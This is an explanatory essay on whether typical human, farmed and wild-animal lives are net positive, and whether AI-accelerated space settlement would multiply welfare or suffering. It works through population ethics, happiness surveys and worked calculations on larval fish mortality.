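# Is the typical sentient life good on balance, and would AI-enabled expansion multiply good or harm?

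## What the question asks and why expansion depends on it

Philosophers, economists and animal scientists have tried to work out whether the lives that now exist are good for the beings who live them. The answer matters beyond Earth, because a civilisation that settles other worlds may take some of Earth's life along. If someone copied all of Earth's inhabitants onto another planet, the copy would hold about eight billion people, the chickens and fish they farm, and a far larger number of wild birds, mammals, fish and insects. The question is whether that copy would add more good or more bad to the universe.

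In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from nearly the same thought experiment, in which humanity as it is now, animals included, colonises space. They could not tell whether the result would be good or bad. The positive conclusion in their title rests on other arguments, mostly about what future people will want and what tools they will have.

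### Sentience, welfare and a net positive life

A sentient being is one that can have experiences that feel good or bad to it, such as pleasure and pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses this definition in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), where he treats all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses and many crustaceans as "sentience candidates". These are animals for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. The bar is deliberately low, so calling a beetle a sentience candidate is far from claiming that it feels pain.

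"Sentience" also has a looser sense, which the review *Animal sentience* separates from the first. In this sense it means the capacity for any subjective experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, uses roughly this sense to decide whose welfare counts. The narrower sense is more useful for weighing good against bad, because a creature that saw colours but felt no pleasure or pain would add nothing to either side.

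Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life, or a moment of it, goes for the being who lives it. Being good for someone is different from simply being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Welfare can be negative. Someone in terrible agony, with no prospect of relief, has a life that is worse for them than no life at all. A life is net positive if its good parts outweigh its bad parts for the one who lives it.

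What counts as a good part depends on the theory of welfare, and each theory suggests its own way of measuring a life.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. So to measure a life, a hedonist would record how it felt from moment to moment and add up the results. This gives zero a natural meaning, as the point where pleasure and pain cancel out.

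Many people resist hedonism because of Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while their bodies lie in a laboratory. If pleasure were all that mattered, plugging in for life would be an excellent choice. Most people don't want to, and they usually say they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had done them. Desire theorists build on that reaction by arguing that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists like this approach because they can infer what people want from their choices, without having to measure what they feel.

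Welfare can't simply be the number of desires a person satisfies, though. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free supply always at hand. The addict satisfies an extra desire each day and is no better off. One fix is to count only "global" desires, the ones people have about their lives as a whole, which avoids the problem because few people want an addict's life. Global desires are closely related to life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. Some philosophers think welfare consists in that overall judgment. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) suggests that life satisfaction may simply be the sum of a person's global desires, so it pairs the global desire theory with measures of life satisfaction and hedonism with measures of momentary feeling.

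Objective-list theorists think that things like knowledge, friendship and health improve a life whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them, but they offer no single measure of how good a life is.

The measures mostly agree about what helps people, though a high income, for example, does more for life satisfaction than for how people feel during the day. They also differ on where the line falls between good and bad lives, because a scale from 0 to 10 has no marked neutral point, the level at which living is worth the same to a person as not existing. And someone can sincerely judge their life worth living even if it contains more pain than pleasure and is therefore bad by a hedonist's standard.

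For a question about all sentient life, the most awkward problem with defining welfare as a verdict on one's whole life is how it treats animals. The Happier Lives Institute points out that dogs have no desires about how their lives go overall, yet most people think a dog's life can go well or badly. If the definition is right, dogs have no welfare, and neither do nearly all the other creatures that expansion would copy. Anyone who wants to include them needs hedonism, a theory of simpler desires, or a list of goods that animals can have. This is one reason the debate about animals is mostly framed in terms of pleasure and suffering, even among people who would never describe their own lives that way.

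### What "typical" can mean

"Is the typical life good?" sounds like one question. It is at least three, and they can have different answers.

The typical human is the easiest case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that the average human life is probably positive, because most people report being fairly content and feel good more often than bad. But "typical" is ambiguous even for humans. The person with median welfare may have a good life while the average across all people is negative, if the worst off suffer intensely enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise this possibility, though they still think total human welfare is positive on most views.

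By the same essay's rough figures, for every human there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. A vertebrate chosen at random would almost never be human, and if insects are sentient, a sentient individual chosen at random would nearly always be an insect or a spider. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the lives of farmed animals are probably negative on average. They find the average for wild animals very unclear, with the many small, short-lived species pulling it down. So the typical human life could be good even if the typical sentient life is bad.

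The average moment of experience is another measure, and it gives long lives more weight than short ones. Suppose a thousand tadpoles hatch in a pond. After one day 999 of them die, and the last becomes a frog that lives for ten years, or 3,650 days. Each of the frog's days scores +1, and each dead tadpole's only day scores −1. (The scores are invented, and whether a day-old tadpole feels anything is an open question.) Counted by individuals, the typical life in the pond is bad. But the days sum to 3,650 − 999 = 2,651, so the average day is good. If dying is so bad that a tadpole's day deserves −4, the sum becomes 3,650 − 3,996 = −346, and the average day is bad too, even though the lifespans haven't changed.

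A randomly chosen moment of experience would also probably be an insect's, if insects have experiences, because insects far outnumber people at any given time. Humans could become central again if we gave a moment of human experience more weight than a moment of a fly's.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model to test how much the weighting of different beings affects the value of spreading present-day life into space. The result was positive, driven by happy humans, when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative, driven by suffering wild animals, when they used the square root of that number. Taking the square root narrows the gap between large and small brains, so an animal with 10,000 times as many neurons as another counts for 100 times as much. Neither formula is obviously better, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz also had low confidence in the model's other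 inputs. But the model shows that two people could agree about how every animal on Earth feels and still disagree about whether spreading that life would be good, because they weight the animals differently.

### From present lives to more lives

Suppose that someone has settled on a meaning of "typical" and concluded that the average life is good. To get from there to "more such lives would be better" takes a further principle, and the usual one is the total view: a population is better the greater its summed welfare. The introductory article *Population Ethics* writes it as

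Value = N × Q

where N is the number of individuals and Q is their average welfare, measured from a neutral life at zero. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 are equally good, since each contains 1,000 units. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world in the same way as making an existing person happier.

The effect of expansion then follows by multiplication. If settlers reproduce today's life on a thousand planets, N grows a thousandfold and Q stays the same, so the total becomes a thousand times as good if Q is positive and a thousand times as bad if Q is negative. A larger expansion doesn't change the sign of the total, but it makes a mistake about the sign more serious. The stakes could be enormous. Gottlieb cites an estimate of at least 10<sup>15</sup> future people, which assumes only a 1% chance that civilisation outlasts the Earth's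 habitable period.

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of splendid ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The objection matters here because the total view would support copying Earth indefinitely even if present average welfare were only just above zero. Gottlieb replies that intuitions about such huge numbers are not obviously trustworthy, and that every rival view also has unwelcome implications.

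The copied planet has a different value under those rival views. On the average view, which ranks populations by Q alone, an exact copy of Earth changes nothing because the average stays the same. Critical-level theorists subtract a threshold α from the value of each life, so the total becomes N × (Q − α), and a world of mildly good lives below the threshold counts as a loss. People with person-affecting views deny that creating happy people is a gain, since nobody would have missed out had those people never existed. Many of them also believe that creating a life of unrelenting misery is bad, so they would count the miserable lives on the new planet but not the happy ones, and even a very good average might not persuade them that the copy is good.

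Within the total view, the argument has two weak points, one of which is the estimate of Q. When Gottlieb sets out the case that extinction would be a colossal loss, the only support for the claim that the people never born would have had worthwhile lives is the aside "we can presume". That presumption is reasonable for humans but much less so for other sentient beings. The conclusion depends on it, because if Q is near zero, a small error is enough to reverse the result.

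The other weak assumption is that Q stays constant. Whatever spreads may not resemble the present average, because settlers might leave most animals behind or machines might go instead. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) stresses that machine industry needs no Earth-like habitat, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) stresses that expansion between stars need not involve large numbers of living travellers. If people travelled without animals, the welfare of the typical human would settle the matter, but if they seeded whole ecosystems, the welfare of insects might settle it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that there is little basis for any extrapolation, since industrial history covers only some 200 years and the future on Earth alone could last perhaps 500 million more.

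### Why AI makes the question practical

AI could bring large-scale space settlement sooner and make it cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that AI-guided robots could then remove the main limit on industrial growth, human labour. Forethought expects the results to include races to grab resources beyond Earth. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (2026) reports that Musk told investors in August 2026 about lunar factories staffed largely by robots. Musk's timelines often slip, but Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac that such a factory would probably make economic sense, because launching from the Moon's weaker gravity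 takes less fuel. The factories would not include forests or farms, but they would begin to provide the transport and industry that settlers need. Decisions about who may use space, and how soon, could come well before anyone has worked out whether the average life is good on balance. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that governments might delay widespread settlement, by treaty or through the choices of leading countries, to keep their options open.

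## The case that human life is good and worth multiplying

The case for multiplying human life starts with what people report about their own wellbeing. In *Most People Are Happy* (1996), the psychologists Diener and Diener gathered the surveys then available and concluded that most people, in most countries, are on the good side of neutral. They were arguing against a pessimistic tradition as old as Sophocles, who wrote that it is best never to be born, and against many of their own colleagues, who believed that people are mostly unhappy.

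### What people report about their lives

Diener and Diener defined positive wellbeing in two ways. Life satisfaction is positive if a person rates it above the midpoint of the scale, which represents being equally satisfied and dissatisfied. Mood is positive if a person has pleasant feelings more of the time than unpleasant ones. The mood definition ignores intensity, so a person who spends nine hours mildly content and one hour in agony still counts as positive.

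In an American survey published in 1960, 89% of people called themselves "very happy" or "pretty happy". The other 11% said "not too happy", the only other option, so nobody could report being miserable. A 1976 study is more informative because its scale had a neutral point. About 84% of Americans scored above neutral and 5% below. Diener and Diener also drew on almost 1,000 surveys from 43 countries. The average country scored 6.33 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 86% of the countries scored above the midpoint. Only India and the Dominican Republic scored below it.

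People tend to doubt such figures. When Diener and Diener asked a group of working adults what share of Americans have positive life satisfaction, the average guess was 56%; the true figure was 82–84%. People are especially sceptical about those with severe disabilities. Yet in one study of patients with spinal cord injuries, who were very unhappy at first, happiness was the strongest emotion for 58% by the third week.

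Respondents might overstate their happiness, so Diener and Diener compared the surveys with other measures. They asked friends and relatives to rate the same people, had participants record their moods every day for weeks, and counted how many good and bad events each could recall in a limited time. In two groups of students, 92% and 98% felt more good than bad on most days. In all five groups, a majority (63% to 79%) recalled more good events than bad ones. The recall test is the weakest of these checks because, as Diener and Diener report, people remember pleasant things more readily than unpleasant ones. The groups were also small, with 39 to 222 people each.

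Later data have supported the claim about feelings but not the one about satisfaction. *Diener et al. (2018)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports a follow-up with 1.47 million people in 160 countries, many of them much poorer than the countries in the 1996 paper. Some 74% of people had felt more positive than negative the day before, and 18% had felt more negative than positive. But only 47% rated their lives above 5 out of 10, with 67% doing so in the happiest fifth of countries and 33% in the least happy fifth.

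Even the 74% is hard to interpret. It comes from yes-or-no questions about whether people had smiled or laughed, enjoyed themselves, or felt emotions such as sadness and anger. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill points out that the positive feeling needed for a laugh is much weaker than the negative feeling needed for depression, yet the method gives the two similar weight.

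The wording of a question matters too. Gallup International's *Happiness, Hope, Economic Optimism* (2016) found that 68% of people across 66 countries felt happy about their lives and 9% unhappy. Gallup, a different polling company, asks about particular bad feelings. Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024) reports that 40% of adults had worried a lot the previous day and 30% had been in physical pain. Both can be true because someone can worry a lot and still be glad to be alive. Together, these results make it likely that most people feel good more often than bad, but they don't show how many would be better off never having lived.

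### How many lives fall below zero

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that most people have lives worth living. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had found no published study of how many people do.

MacAskill estimates that between 5% and 10% of people have lives below the neutral point. About 5% of the world's population place themselves at 0 or 1 on a ladder from 0 to 10, and another 5% at 2. He combined those figures with a British study that put the neutral point between 1 and 2. He acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The British study had 70 participants, some of whom misunderstood the question, and about half gave answers implying that no life on the scale could be worse than neutral.

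For more direct evidence, MacAskill commissioned a survey in the United States and India that asked people whether their lives contained more happiness or more suffering. In the United States, 16% said more suffering, about 40% said more happiness, and over 40% said neither. In India, 9% said more suffering. The samples weren't representative of either country. MacAskill also draws on a study of which moments of the day people would skip if they could.

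If he is right about the 10%, roughly 800 million people have lives that are bad for them. A large majority would still have good lives, but the total could be negative. If nine people in ten had lives worth +1 and the tenth had a life worth −10, the sum would be 9 − 10 = −1. So the case also depends on how bad the worst lives are compared with how good the ordinary ones are, which no survey has measured.

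### Whether being alive is good in itself

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in 1970 that some lives are worth living even though they contain more bad than good. If we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, he wrote, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". On this view, a life stops being worth living only when the bad in it outweighs both the good and the value of experience itself. Some of the 10% of people whose wellbeing MacAskill estimates is below neutral would then have lives worth living.

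Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, objects that there is no sensible size for the bonus. Suppose first that it grows steadily with the length of a life:

bonus = a × years lived

Then an endless life of neutral experience, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship, would build up unlimited value. It would be better than an excellent life of normal length, or even an excellent life of almost a quadrillion years, yet few people would choose it.

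The bonus could instead be the same amount for every life, however long. If it were large enough to make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living, it would also outweigh the same total badness squeezed into a single minute. That minute would be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life. A person who lived only for that minute of torment would, absurdly, have had a life worth living.

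A compromise is a bonus that grows quickly at first and then levels off:

bonus = c × years ÷ (years + n)

Here c is the maximum bonus and n is the number of years it takes to earn half of it. Lee tries n = 73. A 73-year life then gets a bonus of c/2, so it can contain almost c/2 of net badness and still be worth living. A life of the same length whose contents are as good as the other's are bad is worth just under c/2 + c/2 = c. The endless grey life is worth the full c, which is slightly more. A one-year life gets a bonus of c/74, so it can contain almost that much net badness and still be worth living. That is nearly twice the badness per year that the 73-year life can contain, which is about c/146. A larger n puts the grey life further ahead of the good one, while a smaller n allows short lives to be even worse and still count as worth living.

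Someone who agrees with Nagel could accept the first result. Hedonists already face a similar one, since a long enough life of faint, oyster-like pleasure seems better than an excellent human life. Lee replies that nearly everyone agrees pleasure is good, whereas the goodness of bare existence is what is in dispute. Nagel's defender could instead make the bonus tiny, but then it would no longer outweigh the bad in any noticeably bad life.

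If Nagel's view is combined with the total view, a large enough population of people whose lives all contained more bad than good would be better than a smaller population of excellent lives, a result Lee calls "super-repugnant". If the bonus comes from experience itself, every fish and beetle that has experiences should get one too, which could make almost any copy of Earth look good however its animals felt. Lee's argument seems strong enough that the case for human life should rest on what lives contain.

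### Whether a world with people is better than an empty one

Even if most lives contain more good than bad, someone might doubt that creating such lives improves the world. In *Taking Life*, an extract from *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) considers this doubt by comparing two imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion people who enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great art. They relieve many kinds of suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires.

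Those unsatisfied desires matter because Singer takes seriously a theory that treats each new desire as a debt, which satisfying it merely cancels. If someone is thirsty, we have a reason to give them water, but we have no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. The theory explains why it seems wrong to create a child who will be miserable, while nobody has a duty to create a happy one. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so the theory also implies that even the best life leaves a small debt, and that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

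Singer avoids that conclusion by arguing that some things are good whether or not anyone already wants them. Pleasure is the simplest candidate, and love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are others. It seems obvious to Singer that a universe containing these things is better than one containing nothing, but he admits that it is hard to find an argument that would persuade someone who disagrees. He also concedes that an opponent could explain our preference for the Peopled Universe as a by-product of the instinct to have children.

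MacAskill argues that if creating a terrible life can be bad, creating a wonderful one can be good. Most people agree that it would be wrong to create someone who would live for ten years in extreme agony, because that life would be bad for the person who lived it. To picture a wonderful life, he suggests imagining one in which every day is as good as your best day.

Plant (2023) is unconvinced in a review titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Plant argues that almost all the people of the far future are hypothetical, since whether they exist depends on what we do, that it is unclear how anyone can benefit a person who might never exist, and that many philosophers still hold a person-affecting view of this kind after serious reflection. MacAskill's comparison makes the view less comfortable to hold, because its defenders have to explain why misery counts and happiness doesn't,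 but the comparison doesn't refute it.

Singer's conclusion is also narrower than it may look. He stresses that the Peopled Universe is not ours, and ours may contain more misery than happiness. Nor does his principle favour humans in particular. A hedonist who prefers the Peopled Universe to an empty one must also prefer a universe of contented sheep to an empty one, and might have to rank the sheep above the people if the sheep had a larger surplus of pleasure.

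Singer was more hopeful about the actual world in a 2010 column on the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. National Review quotes Singer's view that "for most people, life is worth living". Even if that isn't true yet, he wrote, another century or two should bring a world with far less suffering.

### The argument from progress

History gives some support to Singer's optimism. In the early nineteenth century about 43% of children died before they were five; life expectancy today is 73, according to MacAskill's notes. About 84% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820. The share has been below 10% since 2016, though the World Bank has changed its definition in the meantime. One historian estimates that well over three quarters of people alive in the late 1700s were enslaved, in serfdom or otherwise in bondage. Today about 0.5% of people are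 in forced labour or forced marriage. Knowledge also accumulates, so each generation inherits the medicines and crops that earlier ones developed.

But wealth is an imperfect guide to welfare. MacAskill cites a study in which rural Himba, who are semi-nomadic herders, reported higher life satisfaction than a matched group of Britons. The fall in child deaths is stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a theory of welfare on which it isn't an improvement.

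The other half of the argument is MacAskill's claim that people sometimes pursue good things for their own sake but hardly ever pursue bad things that way. Most harm is a side effect of self-interest, or a mistake. It is therefore fairly easy to imagine an extremely good future, in which people avoid the main dangers, work out what is valuable and produce it. The worst possible future is harder to imagine, because people would have to agree to make things as bad as they could.

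The online essay *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues that people are lazy rather than evil, and cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want. On this view, as technology improves, the easiest way will involve less suffering, and reducing what remains will take less effort.

Factory farming is the obvious counterexample, and the essayist once thought it bad enough to make humanity's existence probably harmful on balance. Technology made the problem worse without anyone having to want chickens to suffer. Farmers used to let chickens outside some of the time, because birds kept indoors developed vitamin D deficiency. Once chemists could synthesise vitamins, chickens could spend their whole lives indoors. Antibiotics then allowed farmers to pack them so tightly that each bird now has about two thirds of a sheet of paper to stand on.

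Proponents reply that better technology may end the factory farming that earlier technology made possible. Growing meat without a conscious animal should eventually take fewer resources than raising one, and the easiest choice will then also be the humane one. Cars and trucks replaced working horses and mules in a similar way. Some consumers already pay extra for products they believe involve less cruelty, and no sizeable group pays extra for more cruelty.

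This is a good reason to expect factory farming to end, but a weaker reason to expect suffering to keep declining, since that would happen only if the cheapest methods didn't need anything that suffers. Commenters on the essay suggested exceptions, such as games with conscious characters and learning processes that depend on suffering. Another worried that people who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets without considering how the animals would fare. Total welfare could also improve steadily but remain negative if the improvement levels off too soon.

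MacAskill thinks the world is getting better even after counting factory farms. His main reason is that the future will probably consist mostly of "agents", who can plan and change their circumstances, rather than "patients", who can feel but depend on what others do to them. Agents have done well since the Industrial Revolution, while farmed animals, the clearest example of patients, have done terribly. His optimism therefore depends partly on future people not creating large numbers of animals, or other dependent beings, with bad lives.

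### What the case needs to reach expansion

Good human lives would make Earth-like expansion good only if the lives of the animals that come along were not bad enough to outweigh them. MacAskill estimates that humans account for less than 0.001% of all the years that vertebrates have lived, and fish for about 80%. He guesses that a fish's life is close to neutral, and when pressed he said that history so far has probably been good on balance.

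His population ethics makes the animals a bigger problem than that guess suggests. To allow for moral uncertainty, he favours a critical-level view with a low but positive threshold, and he infers that the existence of most wild animals is bad even if their lives are slightly pleasant. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 1, a settler's life is worth 3 and a wild animal's is worth 0.5. Measured against the threshold, the settler adds 2 and each animal subtracts 0.5, so four animals cancel one settler. Earth has far more than four vertebrates per person, so if their welfare counted equally with ours, on this view it could be good to send people to other planets but bad to send ecosystems with them.

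Future lives must also be above the threshold, though they can be worse than present ones and needn't be anywhere near perfect. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* illustrates how easily a civilisation could miss most of its potential. If the value of the future were the product of ten factors, each at 90% of its best level, the future would reach only 35% of its maximum value, though it would still be good.

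Diener and Diener proposed that most people have a mildly positive baseline mood, to which they return after good or bad events. Such a baseline would tend to keep people above zero almost anywhere, and settlers would presumably take it with them. But the later survey of 160 countries suggests that temperament alone isn't enough. People in the happiest fifth of countries were twice as likely as those in the least happy fifth to rate their lives above 5, and in extremely bad circumstances most people felt more negative than positive. The welfare of people on a new planet would therefore depend heavily on living conditions there.

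## The case that most wild lives are bad, and the replies to it

MacAskill guesses that a fish's life is close to neutral. But many of the people who have written most about wild animals think most wild lives are bad, mainly because most species produce far more young than can survive. If they are right, settlers who planted forests and stocked oceans on another planet would mostly create animals that die painfully within days.

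The economist Yew-Kwang Ng started the modern debate with *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposed a science of how well individual animals fare. He thought that a typical wild animal starves, is killed by a predator or fails to find a mate, and that it is "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life". Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, quotes this passage and concludes that losing wild habitat is usually good because fewer animals then come into existence. Ng, however, opposes destroying nature because he hopes that people will eventually learn to improve animals' lives.

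Ng also published a mathematical proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, but the proof contained an error. Groff reports in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* that the corrected model doesn't settle which is greater. The simpler argument from early death doesn't depend on the proof.

### Why most animals die young

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, starts from a standard equation for the growth of a population:

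dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, t is time, r is the rate at which they reproduce and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows quickly. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The parents keep breeding, so from then on nearly all the surplus young must die. In a stable population, each pair leaves an average of two offspring to replace it, whether it produces five eggs or five million.

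Biologists describe species that produce many young and invest little in each as r-selected, and species that produce few and look after them as K-selected. Horta acknowledges that this is a simplification, because many animals combine the two strategies. Even some familiar mammals have many young. Brian Tomasik's essay *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009) quotes estimates that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more. If two of each mother's young replace their parents, 18 of the lioness's cubs and 19,998 of the trout's young do not.

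Small animals that have many offspring, as trout do, vastly outnumber animals that have few, as lionesses do. Horta infers that most sentient individuals die soon after they begin to feel anything. They usually starve or are eaten, which is probably painful, and they have had almost no time to enjoy themselves. He concludes that their lives are bad and that nature contains far more suffering than happiness.

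Tomasik, who reaches a similar view, would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. Most small animals don't live that long, so he doubts that their lives could make up for the pain of their deaths.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case in *Most animals have bad lives* (2025). The essay asks readers to imagine waking up alone in a world full of monsters, being constantly hungry and cold, and dying painfully after about a week. Few people would think that life worth living. The comparison is not entirely fair, because readers imagine that life with a human mind, which can feel lonely, dread what is coming and remember something better, whereas a newly hatched fish has no companions to miss.

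People often respond that animals try hard to stay alive, so they must value their lives. This is weak evidence because, as Tomasik and Bentham's Bulldog both point out, most animals probably don't understand death, and evolution would give them a drive to survive no matter how they felt. And if most of an animal's suffering comes from dying, killing itself early wouldn't spare it much.

But an early death is not enough to make a life bad. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) observes that pleasure comes from things like eating and resting, which an animal can do plenty of without ever breeding. Whether its life was good depends on how the pain of its death compares with everything that came before. To judge nature as a whole, we also have to decide how to add up a few long lives and a great many short ones.

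### Adding up long and short lives

Luke Hecht, the science director of the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, has developed a method for doing this. It uses survivorship, the proportion of a generation still alive at each age, which ecologists already record for many species. Hecht, in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare* (2021), defines an animal's "welfare expectancy" at birth as

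W₀ = Σ dₓ × wₓ

where dₓ is the probability that a newborn will die at age x, and wₓ is the total welfare in a life of that length. The sum runs over every possible age at death. It works like life expectancy, but it counts welfare where life expectancy counts years. Another way to do the same sum is to take the average welfare at each age and weight it by the share of the generation that lives to experience it.

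The same conditions can suit adult animals and harm the young. In a crowded pond, young great crested newts compete for food, grow less and die more often. Adults in the same pond find more mates, and they survive better because predators have more newts to choose from. A biologist who looked only at the adults would get the wrong idea of what life is like for most newts.

Most animals die before adulthood, although most of the animals we notice are adults. Hecht compared life expectancy with the longest known lifespan in 152 populations of fish, birds, mammals and reptiles, and found that life expectancy was typically less than 20% of the maximum. The percentage is probably even lower for the typical animal, because the comparison gives each population equal weight, while short-lived species tend to have more members. It also includes only 16 populations of fish and no insects.

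A hypothetical life table extends the earlier tadpole example. Suppose 1,000 animals hatch, and 900 live for one day, 90 for 30 days and 10 for 1,000 days. Each ordinary day adds 1 to an animal's welfare, and dying subtracts D, which is the same for every animal. The last column sets D at 13.6.

| Lifespan | Number of animals | Total days lived | Value of each life if D = 13.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
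| 1 day | 900 | 900 | −12.6 |
| 30 days | 90 | 2,700 | +16.4 |
| 1,000 days | 10 | 10,000 | +986.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 13,600 | average 0 |

The 1,000 animals live a total of 13,600 days, and all of them die. If a death is as bad as D ordinary days are good, their total welfare is 13,600 − 1,000D, which is zero when D is 13.6. At that point 90% of the animals still have bad lives, but ten survivors live 10,000 of the days, which offsets most of the negative welfare in the bad lives.

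As with the tadpoles, most of these animals can have bad lives while the total is positive. This happens here whenever a death cancels out the good of more than one day of life but less than 13.6 days. Browning and Veit accuse their opponents of overlooking this possibility, and Horta does move from the claim that most individuals have bad lives to the claim that suffering prevails. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may still care more about the 900 than about the total.

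As broods get larger, the harm per death needed to make the total negative falls quickly. Suppose that the same 100 longer-lived animals came from a brood of 100,000, and the other 99,900 died after a day. The brood would live 112,600 days and die 100,000 deaths, so each death would only have to cancel out the value of about 1.1 days of life to make the total negative. Many fish are closer to this case than to the first one, so whether their total is positive or negative depends almost entirely on what happens in the first few days of life.

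### Whether the young feel anything

The 900 hatchlings might not be sentient. Browning and Veit point out that many larvae have undeveloped nervous systems and sense organs, so their experience could be dim or absent.

If so, the totals in the table change a great deal. If sentience begins on the second day, the 900 deaths no longer count, and neither does anyone's first day. That leaves 12,600 days and 100 deaths, so each death must offset 126 days of life to cancel the good. If a hatchling instead has a 10% chance of being sentient on its first day, counting first-day experiences and deaths at a tenth of their usual weight gives 12,700 days and 190 deaths. Each death then has to offset only about 67 days, so even a 10% chance of first-day sentience cuts the break-even figure by almost half.

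Researchers don't know when sentience begins in most species, but they have some clues. Tomasik describes a European Food Safety Authority report on animals in experiments, which recommends protecting fish, amphibians, octopuses and their relatives once they can feed independently. Chicks respond to touch, sound and light in a coordinated way three or four days before they hatch. A mammal fetus, by contrast, probably isn't conscious until it is born and starts to breathe. Some young animals are surprisingly capable. Skink embryos that sense a predator can burst out of their eggs within seconds and sprint away, and striped bass hunt tiny crustaceans a few days after hatching.

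These clues suggest that the animals most likely to be sentient are those that have survived long enough to need food, and are therefore old enough to starve. They don't prove that a larva suffers. Regulators may reasonably set the age of protection early as a precaution against cruelty, and a fish could catch prey without feeling anything.

The pessimists have already allowed for much of this. In his estimate for fish, Bentham's Bulldog assumes that there are 500,000 eggs for every adult that survives to breed, and that only about 1,000 of those eggs develop into larvae, each with a 50% chance of being conscious. He still concludes that most fish have bad lives, so he disagrees with Browning and Veit mainly about how much those larvae suffer as they die.

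### How bad it is to die

Horta tried to show that even very brief suffering adds up. He took a population of about a million Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine and supposed that each lays two million eggs. He gave each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish and each young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and he assumed that it suffers for just ten seconds before it dies:

2 trillion eggs × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds

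This is about 6,300 years of suffering every time the cod breed. But each calendar year, a million adult cod live a total of a million years. If they breed annually and enjoy their lives, the suffering would outweigh the enjoyment only if those ten seconds were more than about 160 times as bad as ordinary life is good.

Browning and Veit redo the sum for a single female. With the same odds, her two million eggs lead to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or 2.3 days. Two of her offspring survive and live for 16 years each, which makes 11,680 days. Browning and Veit score dying at −100, the worst possible, and adult life at only 0.1. The survivors' enjoyment then comes to 1,168 and the suffering to about 231, so enjoyment wins by roughly five to one. (Their paper puts the ratio at over eight, but these inputs give five.)

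That result is fragile. Horta's figure of two million eggs is for one spawning, and a cod that lives for 16 years can spawn many times. If the female laid that many in each of ten years, the suffering would be ten times as great, or about twice the enjoyment. The assumption that each young fish suffers for ten seconds matters even more. If each took a day to starve, a single spawning would lead to 20,000 days of dying, after the discount for doubtful sentience, compared with 11,680 days of adult life.

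Bentham's Bulldog makes almost exactly this change. He assumes that his 1,000 larvae take about a day to die, since many of them probably starve. He counts them at half weight, which gives 500 days of dying, and younger larvae add about a week. The one surviving adult lives for a year, which he reduces to nine months because he is only 75% confident that adult fish are conscious. On these figures, fish spend about 1.8 times as long dying young as living as adults. If that is right, it is hard to see how life could be good on balance for a typical fish species.

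But if the 1,000 larvae died in ten minutes instead of a day, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to about 0.04. Dying would then have to be about 26 times as bad as adult life is good to outweigh it. The result therefore depends heavily on how many young fish starve slowly and how many are eaten first. Bentham's Bulldog says that most of them probably starve, but he gives no data.

The same uncertainty affects the invented life table. For a death to cancel out the good of 13.6 ordinary days, dying would have to be about 14 times as bad as ordinary life is good if it took a day, almost 2,000 times as bad if it took ten minutes, and about 118,000 times as bad if it took ten seconds. The first figure seems easy to believe, but the last would be hard to believe of any animal.

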